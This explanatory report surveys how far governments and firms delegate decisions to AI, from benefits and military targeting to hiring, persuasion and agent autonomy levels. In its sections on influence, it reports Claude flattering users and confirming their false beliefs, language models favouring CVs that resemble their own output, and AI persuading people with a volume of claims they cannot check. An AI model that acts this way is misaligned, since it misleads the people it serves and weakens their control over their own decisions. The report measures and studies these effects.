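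Both figures describe the combined work of staff and software, so they don't measure delegation. They can't show which of the two made the errors or whether an employee would have reached the same decision without the software. Processing may be faster because staff spend less time searching for documents and as much as before on judgement, or because they have started to accept what the software presents. The VA could distinguish these explanations by publishing the time staff spend on decisions separately from the time they spend gathering evidence.

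The register is notably incomplete for the Dutch agency that pays childcare and other allowances. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 because the agency had falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. An algorithm had selected some of those parents for checks. The agency planned to complete its part in 2026, a year later than the tax authority, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance.

### Immigration and borders

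Canada's border agency scores courier packages for risk and uses a program that marks "pre-determined areas of concern" in security screening. Canadian officers who review employers' requests to hire temporary foreign workers use another system, which highlights the details it classifies as essential. The officers make the decisions, but an officer with many files may read only the highlighted parts. If the system does not highlight a fact that matters to the employer's case, she could miss it despite her formal authority over the decision.

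The US Department of Homeland Security has more than 50 high-impact uses of AI and published an update on them in July, three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the department removed the high-impact label from a database that immigration officers use to screen visa applications. The tool uses facial recognition to detect fraud, but the department considers it an advanced search function whose output is not a principal basis for any decision. That could be right if an officer investigates each match, but if officers usually refuse applicants whose faces match a suspicious record, the search determines the refusal.

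The border agency removed the label from another system, which travellers use to verify their identity on a phone. It gave no explanation, and it deleted the information it had already published on the system's safeguards. Outsiders now have less evidence about those safeguards than they had in January, though the safeguards may still be in place.

### Medicare payments and prior authorisation

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, receives four to five million claims a day. About 250 models search them for suspicious billing patterns, and about 500 investigators work on fraud. If each investigator examined 20 claims a day, together they would see at most 0.25% of the total. The models therefore strongly influence which claims a person sees.

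The models did not necessarily take this power from people. Investigators could never have read every claim, so without the models they would have found suspicious ones through other means, such as tips or simple statistical rules. The agency also pairs AI output with lawyers and investigators, who spend hours on the highest-risk cases. Here AI seems to have real authority over who comes under suspicion and much less over what happens afterwards.

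Prior authorisation affects care more directly, because the insurer decides before the treatment whether it will pay. In January 2026 Medicare began a six-state trial called WISeR, in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as some nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. Medicare's administrators said when they announced the trial in 2025 that licensed clinicians would make the final decisions. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse more requests. Publishing the number of refusals per clinician per day would help show how much independent judgement the clinicians exercise.

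Private insurers also cover many Medicare patients, and some of the evidence on how they use AI comes from litigation. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, families of patients alleged that UnitedHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care, and that it had an error rate of 90%. The company denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the care a patient may need. The 90% is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and few patients appeal, so even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how often the algorithm was wrong about everyone else.

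The federal inventory gives little information about either arrangement. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services, which administers Medicare, classifies only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact. Private insurers are not federal agencies, so they don't have to list the algorithms they use for their own patients.

### Policing

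The Justice Department lists 314 AI uses, of which 170 support law enforcement. In January 2026 the FBI disclosed nine deployed high-impact uses and had not completed the required safeguards for any of them. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the unfinished safeguards included the impact assessments and that the department called its own inventory incomplete. The department also missed the April deadline. As a result, there is little public evidence of how well the tools work.

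One of the uses the department downgraded is software that helps triage threats at FBI field offices. Agents decide whether to investigate, so the department can argue that the software is not the principal basis for their decisions. However, if the software puts a real threat near the bottom of a long list, an agent may not reach it in time. To learn how often this happens, the department would need to compare the software's ranking with one made by experienced agents.

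State and local forces do most American policing, and the federal inventory doesn't cover them. Britain requires central government to publish records in its register but only encourages local police forces to do so. The registers therefore contain the least information about AI use by the officers most people are likely to meet.

### Drafting laws and rules

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. He had chosen its purpose, and his colleagues approved the text without knowing that an AI had written it. The ordinance still needed human votes, and all the minimal coalitions on the council consisted of people. AI controlled the wording to the extent that the councillors did not check or change it.

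Such cases are hard to count because nobody has to disclose them. OMB lets agencies report "generating first drafts" as one of the 20 common uses that they list only collectively. An agency that uses a chatbot to write a press release and one that uses it to write a safety regulation could have the same entry, unless the second classifies the use as high-impact. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. Whether carrying out this plan would delegate rulemaking to AI depends on how much of the text officials change and whether they have time to consider alternatives.

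In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to track the effects of laws and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. It later announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, aims to automate all its government processes by 2027.

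Each announcement describes the goal much more clearly than the authority given to the AI. An advisory member has no vote, so the AI would hold none of the cabinet's formal authority, though its advice could still have influence. The 70% is a forecast of speed, and even if it came true, it would not show who chose the content of a law. Full automation of processes could mean that software issues licences according to fixed rules, much as the Dutch computer calculated student grants. Evidence of delegated lawmaking would have to include the AI's proposals, the versions that became law and the changes people made in between.

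In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement and said it would make public tenders free of corruption. But a presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Diella had previously been an assistant on the government's online portal, where it helped people find services and obtain documents.

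Diella's announced authority was over public contracts, but its documented work was helping people with paperwork, and a politician kept legal responsibility. Rama said the transfer of authority would happen in steps. One could check how far it has gone by finding out, for each tender, whether Diella set the criteria, ranked the bids or chose the winner, and whether an official could overrule it. An AI system with no official title that ranks all the bids in another country's tenders might have more real authority than an AI minister that only answers questions.

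### Military targeting

In accounts of targeting from both armies and their critics, a person usually approves each strike. The accounts differ on what the software contributes and how much the person checks.

The most detailed allegations are about Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli news outlets, published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

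The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine independently whether each target met the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

Both sides therefore agree that Lavender exists, that it plays a role in intelligence work, and that officers have formal authority over strikes. They disagree about whether officers also have real authority. If the six officers are right, a reviewer could approve 1,000 recommendations in under six hours, about 100 of them wrong, and checking the person's sex would catch few of the errors. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the reviewer's probability of knowing enough to decide for herself would then be close to zero. If the military is right, analysts reach their own conclusions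 and the database only saves them time. Logs of how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a target could help settle this, but they aren't public.

American officials have been more open about using AI to find targets. The main system is Maven, which combines images and other data and marks possible targets on a map. In February 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command told Bloomberg that machine learning had helped identify targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that people checked the AI's recommendations. In the same report, a targeting officer from an army unit that trained with Maven estimated that he could approve up to 80 targets an hour with it, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it.

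The shorter time may be harmless if Maven does the searching and the officer spends as long as before on the decision, but it may also mean that the officer studies each target less. Bloomberg reported that the unit's soldiers recognised tanks correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, so accepting Maven's suggestions too readily could make the results worse. The officer's approval on the screen is only one stage, since commanders and lawyers may also examine a target before anyone attacks it.

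More recent reports concern language models. According to Brookings, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, to help with the attack on Venezuela in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro. "Help" could mean anything from summarising documents to proposing targets, so the report is evidence of use but not, by itself, of delegation.

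The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require a person to approve each target, so compliance with it wouldn't show how much of the judgement came from people.

### When there aren't enough people to check

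Governments often answer concerns about AI by promising to keep a *human in the loop*, someone who checks or approves what the system does. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called this "untenable" at an event in October 2026 because of cuts to staff and contract support. He wants AI tools to do the work and then report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the network. An adviser at the US border agency disagreed at the same event and favoured human involvement.

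Rojas is one official, and he was speaking mainly about IT and security, where a mistake may be easier to reverse than a refused benefit. But his reason applies elsewhere too. The US tax agency, the IRS, lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, according to a GAO report that FedTech cites. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses. A staff shortage gives an agency a reason to automate and leaves fewer people to check the automation. A register might not show this change, because a system's entry could stay the same while its reviewers left.

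### What the gaps do to an overall estimate

Usable figures for the share of decisions that are automated exist for some functions, such as tax assessment in Germany, but not for most of the functions in this section. The US inventory has no entries from the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. Brookings notes that it also omits any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Britain's disclosure rules cover its defence ministry but allow it to withhold sensitive information, including the existence of a tool. The Dutch Ministry of Defence started to list its algorithms at the end of 2023, and most of its units have finished looking for high-risk systems. None of these governments publishes the share of military targets that AI proposed or the share of laws that it drafted.

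Missing data can make an overall figure almost meaningless. Suppose a researcher finds that AI makes 30% of the decisions in functions that carry 60% of the total weight, and has no data on the other 40%. AI's overall share could be anywhere from 18%, if it makes none of the missing decisions, to 58%, if it makes all of them. Reporting 30% would mean assuming that AI makes the same share of decisions in areas such as secret targeting as in areas such as published tax assessments.

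That assumption would be hard to defend because the gaps are not random. Governments tend to exempt defence, intelligence and security, where a wrong decision can kill or imprison someone. These functions would deserve large weights in any measure of control, so each missing one widens the range considerably. The error could go either way. Secrecy may hide extensive delegation, but armed forces may also delegate less than a tax office because the consequences of mistakes are worse.

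For ordinary administration, governments could publish better data without revealing how their systems work. A register could list how many cases each system handled each year, how many of them a person examined, and how many of those the person decided differently. Canada could add these figures to the second version of its register, which is due by the end of 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026).

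## AI influence on decisions that people still make

AI can affect decisions that people still make. Loan officers at a bank may read an AI recommendation before each decision, a manager may interview only the applicants on a software-generated shortlist, and a minister may sign a letter that a language model drafted. A measure that attributes each decision to whoever signs it would put AI's share at 0% in all three cases.

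### Comparing decisions with and without the advice

The bank can easily record how often its officers follow the recommendations, but this figure, like an override rate, doesn't show what the officers would have decided without the advice.

A bank could run an experiment to measure how much an AI's recommendations change its loan officers' decisions. The AI would produce a recommendation for every application, but the bank would show it to the officer in only a randomly chosen half of cases. Suppose the officers' decisions match the recommendation in 95% of the cases where they see it and 85% of the cases where they don't. Seeing the recommendation then changed about 10% of decisions. If the second figure were 55%, it would have changed about 40%, even though the officers followed the recommendation just as often when they saw it. Both results are minimums, because seeing a recommendation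 may also lead some officers to decide against it when they would otherwise have agreed, and those changes offset some of the changes toward agreement.

The bank has to choose the cases at random because officers who could choose for themselves would probably consult the AI mainly when they were unsure. Even with random selection, officers who have used the system for years may have come to make decisions more like its recommendations. Their unaided decisions would show what they would do without the AI today, which may differ from what they did before the bank adopted it.

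For shortlists, the number of options the AI removed before anyone looked also matters. If software passes 20 of 500 job applicants to a manager, it has removed 96% of the applicants, though she might have rejected most of those 480 anyway. She could estimate how many she would have interviewed by reading a random sample of 48 of their applications. If she would have interviewed five of the people in the sample, the software probably removed about 50 people she would have interviewed.

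Asking managers how much they rely on AI is a poor way to measure its influence on their decisions. In a survey for the software company Confluent, covered in ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI*, 62% of British business leaders said they used AI to make most of their decisions. The question is too vague, because a leader who has a chatbot summarise sales reports and one who approves whatever it recommends could both say yes.

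### Recommendations and shortlists in hiring

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, compared the hiring choices that 528 people made with and without AI recommendations. Participants read a job description and five CVs, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Each participant did this once without AI recommendations, once with balanced ones and twice with recommendations biased towards or against White candidates. The researchers had checked beforehand that the main candidates were similarly qualified.

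The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the AI recommended candidates from only one group, participants followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. Roughly half of their choices would have favoured that group anyway, so the advice shifted the result by about 40 percentage points. Some participants followed biased recommendations that they considered poor or unimportant, so asking people whether they trust the AI wouldn't reliably reveal its influence.

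The researchers simulated the AI, and nobody's job depended on the choices. Real recruiters might check more carefully because they have to work with the people they hire, or less carefully because they have hundreds of CVs to read. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, said that privacy concerns make real hiring data almost impossible to obtain.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions, all screened by the vendor pymetrics. Employers received a label of "recommend" or "do not recommend" for each application (Stanford HAI, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, 2026). At about 11% of the positions, the software recommended Black applicants at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group, which fails a common American test for discrimination. If it had recommended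 Black and Asian applicants as often as the most-recommended group, 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced. This figure compares the software's recommendations with fairer ones. Measuring its effect on employers' choices would require knowing whom they would have picked without the software.

A shared vendor can also remove the same person from many employers' shortlists. Suppose four employers each reject 40% of applicants. If they decide independently, about 2.6% of the people who apply to all four get four rejections. If they all use the same score and threshold, 40% do. In the pymetrics data, 10% of people who made four applications were rejected every time, which was more than independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms. But those were test applications, which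 probably varied less in quality than real ones. Employers who share no software may also all reject the same weak applicants.

Surveys disagree widely about how often AI rejects job applicants before a person reviews them. In CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, 65% of employers said AI automatically rejects some candidates before human review. In CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, only 6% of hiring managers said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants* reports that 92% of 25 recruiters said their systems don't reject CVs for their content or formatting.

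The differences may come partly from what people count as a rejection. The 25 recruiters said many candidates get no interview because of the number of applications and their timing. If software ranks someone 400th and the recruiter stops reading after 50, the software hasn't rejected her, but nobody will see her application. A better measure would be the share of applications that no person opened, whatever status the software gave them.

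AI screening also removes some kinds of applications more often than others. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested language models on 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI became common, and found that the models systematically favour text resembling their own output. A strong applicant who writes her own CV could therefore miss the shortlist because of its style, without the manager knowing.

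Some employers have run randomised trials of AI screening. The World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025) describes one that assigned applicants to either conventional automated CV ranking or an AI-led interview. Of those who reached human interviews, 53% of the AI-interviewed group succeeded, significantly more than in the other group. The trial shows which screening method better matched the human interviewers' judgments, but not whom they would have chosen from the full pool, because both groups had been screened automatically first. Chicago Booth describes a larger trial in which researchers randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. People made every hiring decision, so counting automated decisions would have shown no difference between the groups.

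### How far AI can change people's minds

AI can also influence a decision earlier, by changing the views that people bring to it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people had text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, to separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of taking part.

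| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above control | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the first experiment, AI moved opinions by about 13 points compared with hearing no argument, but only 4.6 points more than an elite debater did. A measure of AI's influence on public opinion therefore depends on what the conversations with AI replace.

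The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were largely unable to tell when their partner gave them false information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, likewise reports that factual detail persuaded people, while the evidence on tailoring messages to the individual was mixed.

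Another experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. But a small or short-lived effect can still matter if it occurs just before a vote, or if people talk to AI every day.

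The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. The 13 points therefore can't simply be applied to an official who asks an assistant about a benefits claim. Measuring the effect on her would require comparing her decisions with and without the assistant.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of AI's influence in ordinary use, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might be misled about which species live there, be pressured into caring less about it, or send an AI-written public comment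 that misstates her position.

The researchers could rarely observe whether any of this happened, so they mainly measured the potential for it. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

| Potential distortion | What counts as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | 0.076% |
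| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | About 0.017% |

The last figure comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, which gives it as one in 6,000. Even at these small shares, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with under 1% in software development.

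An AI's potential to influence people doesn't establish that it changed anything. The study compares this potential to the power of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what she knows about her illness, but may use that power entirely in her interest. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by flattering them and agreeing with what they already thought. Some users would probably have kept those beliefs without Claude, and the study has no comparison group to show how many.

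The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who sent a message drafted by Claude and then wrote that she regretted it. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%, but none of value judgements. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may not return to the chat to say so. But if the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Over 95% of the classifier's severity grades were within one level of human grades, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

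Users tended to like the conversations that the study considers risky. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, which they often showed by expressing regret. A company that judged its assistant by user satisfaction could therefore miss or even encourage distorted beliefs.

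A reader of the forum post about the study, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, asked how the study would count good advice that gradually weakens people's habit of deciding for themselves. In most cases the study wouldn't count it as disempowerment, because its definition excludes someone who follows accurate advice that fits her values, even if she never makes a decision without it. Her dependence still matters for measuring control, because whoever changes the AI's advice could change her decisions.

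Anthropic co-wrote the study and holds the data. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies of Claude usage data in a pilot programme in spring 2026. Wider access would let other researchers repeat the analysis with different definitions.

### What AI-written text can show

Official documents are public, so anyone can check them for signs of AI. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran about 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources through Pangram, a commercial detector whose maker helped fund the study. The detector flagged almost no text in documents from 2021. In documents from the first four months of 2026, it flagged an average of 5% of the text in the American ones and 7% in the Chinese ones, though only four of the ten sources showed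 statistically significant signs of AI.

China's internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules on generative AI, had the highest average, at 13%. The US Army journal *Military Review* had 10%. The detector found no sign of AI in news releases from the White House science office or in AI-related documents from the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules. However, the 2026 sample for the science office contained only five documents.

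Other studies also find more AI-written text, but they measure it differently. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) found a steady rise in such content in Britain and Sweden since 2022. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that 9.1% of recent articles were partly or fully AI-generated. This is a share of articles, whereas Atkinson and O'Bryan measured a share of text. If AI wrote a tenth of the text in every article, the share of articles would be 100% and the share of text 10%.

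Even a perfect detector would provide only weak evidence of who controlled the content. It would flag a policy that a minister decided in every detail but had AI write up, and miss one that she took from AI and wrote up herself. Atkinson and O'Bryan note that their method can't yet distinguish drafting from editing or summarising. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026), which found a rapid change of style in press releases from members of the US Congress, cautions that this doesn't show that a machine replaced a politician or a staff writer.

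*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI suggestions for whole paragraphs improved people's writing, but suggestions for single sentences didn't. The people who received whole paragraphs also felt less ownership of the text. *Who's in Charge?* describes an earlier experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions in the finished texts. AI help with drafting can therefore influence content even when a person remains the author.

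A ministry could test how AI influences its policy advice by randomly assigning some staff to write briefings with AI and others to write them without it. It would then compare the two groups' recommendations, which matter more for control than how much of the text AI wrote.

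## Autonomy levels of deployed agents

An *autonomy level* is a grade for how far a system acts without human instruction or approval. A minister can change a letter that a language model has drafted for her, but if an agent can send the letter itself, she can change it only when the agent pauses for her approval. The grade depends on how an organisation sets up the system as well as on the software, so the same agent can have different levels in two offices.

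### Two ways to grade an agent

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice of grading automation to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
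| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program determines that it should |
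| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The 2000 version also separates four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level at each stage.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) grade an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to its user. They illustrate all five of their levels with the same example, an agent asked for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

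| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises texts on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and divide the tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for her views, for example on which literature to explore; she can request changes but not make them herself |
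| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to her only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs consent for a consequential step |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; she can read its log and shut it down, but not steer it |

Suppose a bank's agent processes loan applications. It requests missing documents and sets each loan's terms by itself, but an officer has to approve every payment. On the ten-level scale, the payments are at level 5 and the document requests are at level 7 or 8, depending on whether the agent always reports them. On the five-level scale, the whole arrangement is L4, with the officer as approver.

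If the bank changes its rule so that the agent pays out each loan unless the officer objects within two hours, the payments move to level 6 on the ten-level scale. The five-level scale has no obvious place for this rule, because an approver has to consent and an observer can't stop an individual payment. The change matters when the officer is ill, because all the loans then go out instead of none. The ten-level scale also has a gap, since it grades one decision at a time and doesn't show whether the agent or the officer planned the work.

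Both scales measure approval better than discretion. The Dutch student grants computer would rank near the top of either, although it had almost no discretion. A measure of control has to consider both autonomy and *agency*, which Feng and colleagues treat separately. They describe agency as the capacity to form and carry out an intention, and link it to the tools an agent has. In their example, a program that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency.

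Labels from different scales are also easy to confuse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions, includes a scale on which "consultant" is level 2 and describes an AI system that gives substantial help when a person asks. On Feng and colleagues' scale, "consultant" is level 3 and describes the person. If a bank announced "consultant-level" agents, it could mean that its staff lead the work or that its agents do.

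The "user" also need not be human. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in a multi-agent system is often another agent. If a planning agent at the bank directs every step of a payment agent, the payment agent is at L1 even though no person is involved. Measuring human control would require grading the whole chain of agents by the role of the nearest person.

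### Ability, permission and use

The amount of work an agent can do alone can differ from the amount its owner permits and the amount it does in practice. Suppose the bank's agent could handle 90 of 100 applications as well as an officer. The bank lets it pay out loans of up to €5,000 without approval, which covers 60 of the applications, but officers choose to decide 20 of those themselves. The agent therefore handles 40 alone, which is the figure for delegation in use. That figure could rise to 60 if the officers stopped stepping in.

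Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design decision. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each action, or let a weak one run alone on simple tasks. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) also attributes autonomy to configuration. More tools let an agent do more kinds of things, but its settings determine how many steps it takes between prompts.

Ordinary capability tests therefore can't establish an agent's level, so Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and counts as L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a person joins in, at first only to approve or reject steps, then to give advice, and in later rounds to share the work. The help the agent needed to reach that rate determines its level.

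The procedure doesn't fully separate an agent's design from its ability. An agent would fail the first round if its developer made it wait for permission to send emails, but also if it wrote them too badly. In the second case, the same agent with the same settings might pass as L5 on easier tasks.

The paper also suggests *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an outside body permits an agent to operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent got new tools or moved to a new environment. A certificate would record only what is permitted, and a limit of L4 might achieve little if users approved everything. For example, Feng and colleagues consider an agent that needs a simple approval before it can earn money about as risky as one that needs none.

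### What agent products allow

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which is public, is the broadest survey of how much autonomy agent products permit. It documented 30 prominent agents and graded them on the five-level scale.

| Type of agent | Number | Typical levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1–L3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4–L5 |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | L1–L2 while a firm designs them, often L3–L5 once they run |

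Many products cover several levels. ChatGPT Agent ranges from L2 to L4 and needs the user's approval at checkout. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, is at L4 to L5 because it works on its own once it has a task. Staufer and colleagues point out that users of a chat application may not anticipate when a request will lead to actions on the web rather than just an answer.

With enterprise agents, the person who designs the agent may be absent when it acts. In HubSpot's Breeze, for example, a business user designs an agent by filling in templates and choosing which actions need approval. Breeze requires approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically when a database changes can run in the background without it, at L5. A bank using such a product might handle thousands of cases with no human decision after the design stage.

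The index can't show how common autonomous agents are, because it includes only products that reach at least L2. It also grades the most capable version a customer could readily set up, which may be more autonomous than the version most customers run. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behave. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments.

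Twenty of the agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four that can act autonomously, including Breeze, have no documented way. They may still have one, and whether they do matters for the grade because even at L5 the user is assumed to have an off-switch.

*Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which seems to contradict the index's L5 grades. The disagreement is probably about what "fully" means. An L5 agent completes a task without involving its user, but a person may still have chosen the task. The five-level scale covers only what happens after the request.

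Firms often give agents less autonomy than the products allow. Stein cites a survey of practitioners in which 68% of those who had deployed agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person had to intervene.

### Tools that let agents act

Many agents use tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects agents to other programs and data. Stein collected 177,436 public MCP tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into *perception* tools, which read data; *reasoning* tools, which analyse it; and *action* tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Human experts agreed with the model on 81% of the tools they checked.

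Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. They make up only 36% of published tools, so counting tools instead of downloads would understate demand for agents that can act. General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, caused most of the rise. An agent that controls a browser can use nearly any website it has a password for, rather than being limited to one kind of action, such as making payments.

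Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions have grown quickly. Stein rated the stakes using an American survey that asks workers how much their decisions usually affect other people or their employer. Each tool gets the rating of the occupation it supports, so the rating is the same whether the tool moves €10 or €10 million.

Download counts are a rough measure of use because they record installations. A firm that installs a payment tool once and makes 10,000 payments with it counts for less than a developer who installs it on two computers and never uses it. Download counts were available for 3,854 of the 19,388 packages in which developers publish the tools. Software-related tools account for 90% of the downloads, and Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

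The method has some promise as an early signal. An unofficial Google Calendar tool appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added its own to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. Stein also tested the method with British financial authorities, who could use it to see payment tools spread before many customers have them.

AI increasingly helps build the tools that agents use. Among new MCP packages, the share with visible signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. This assistance makes it easier to extend what agents can do, but its growth doesn't show that agents are extending their own powers, because a person may have requested, tested and published each tool.

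### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed data on autonomy in use. It measures *turns* in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts to work and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that these new users contributed to the decline, as did a return from holiday projects to more limited work tasks.

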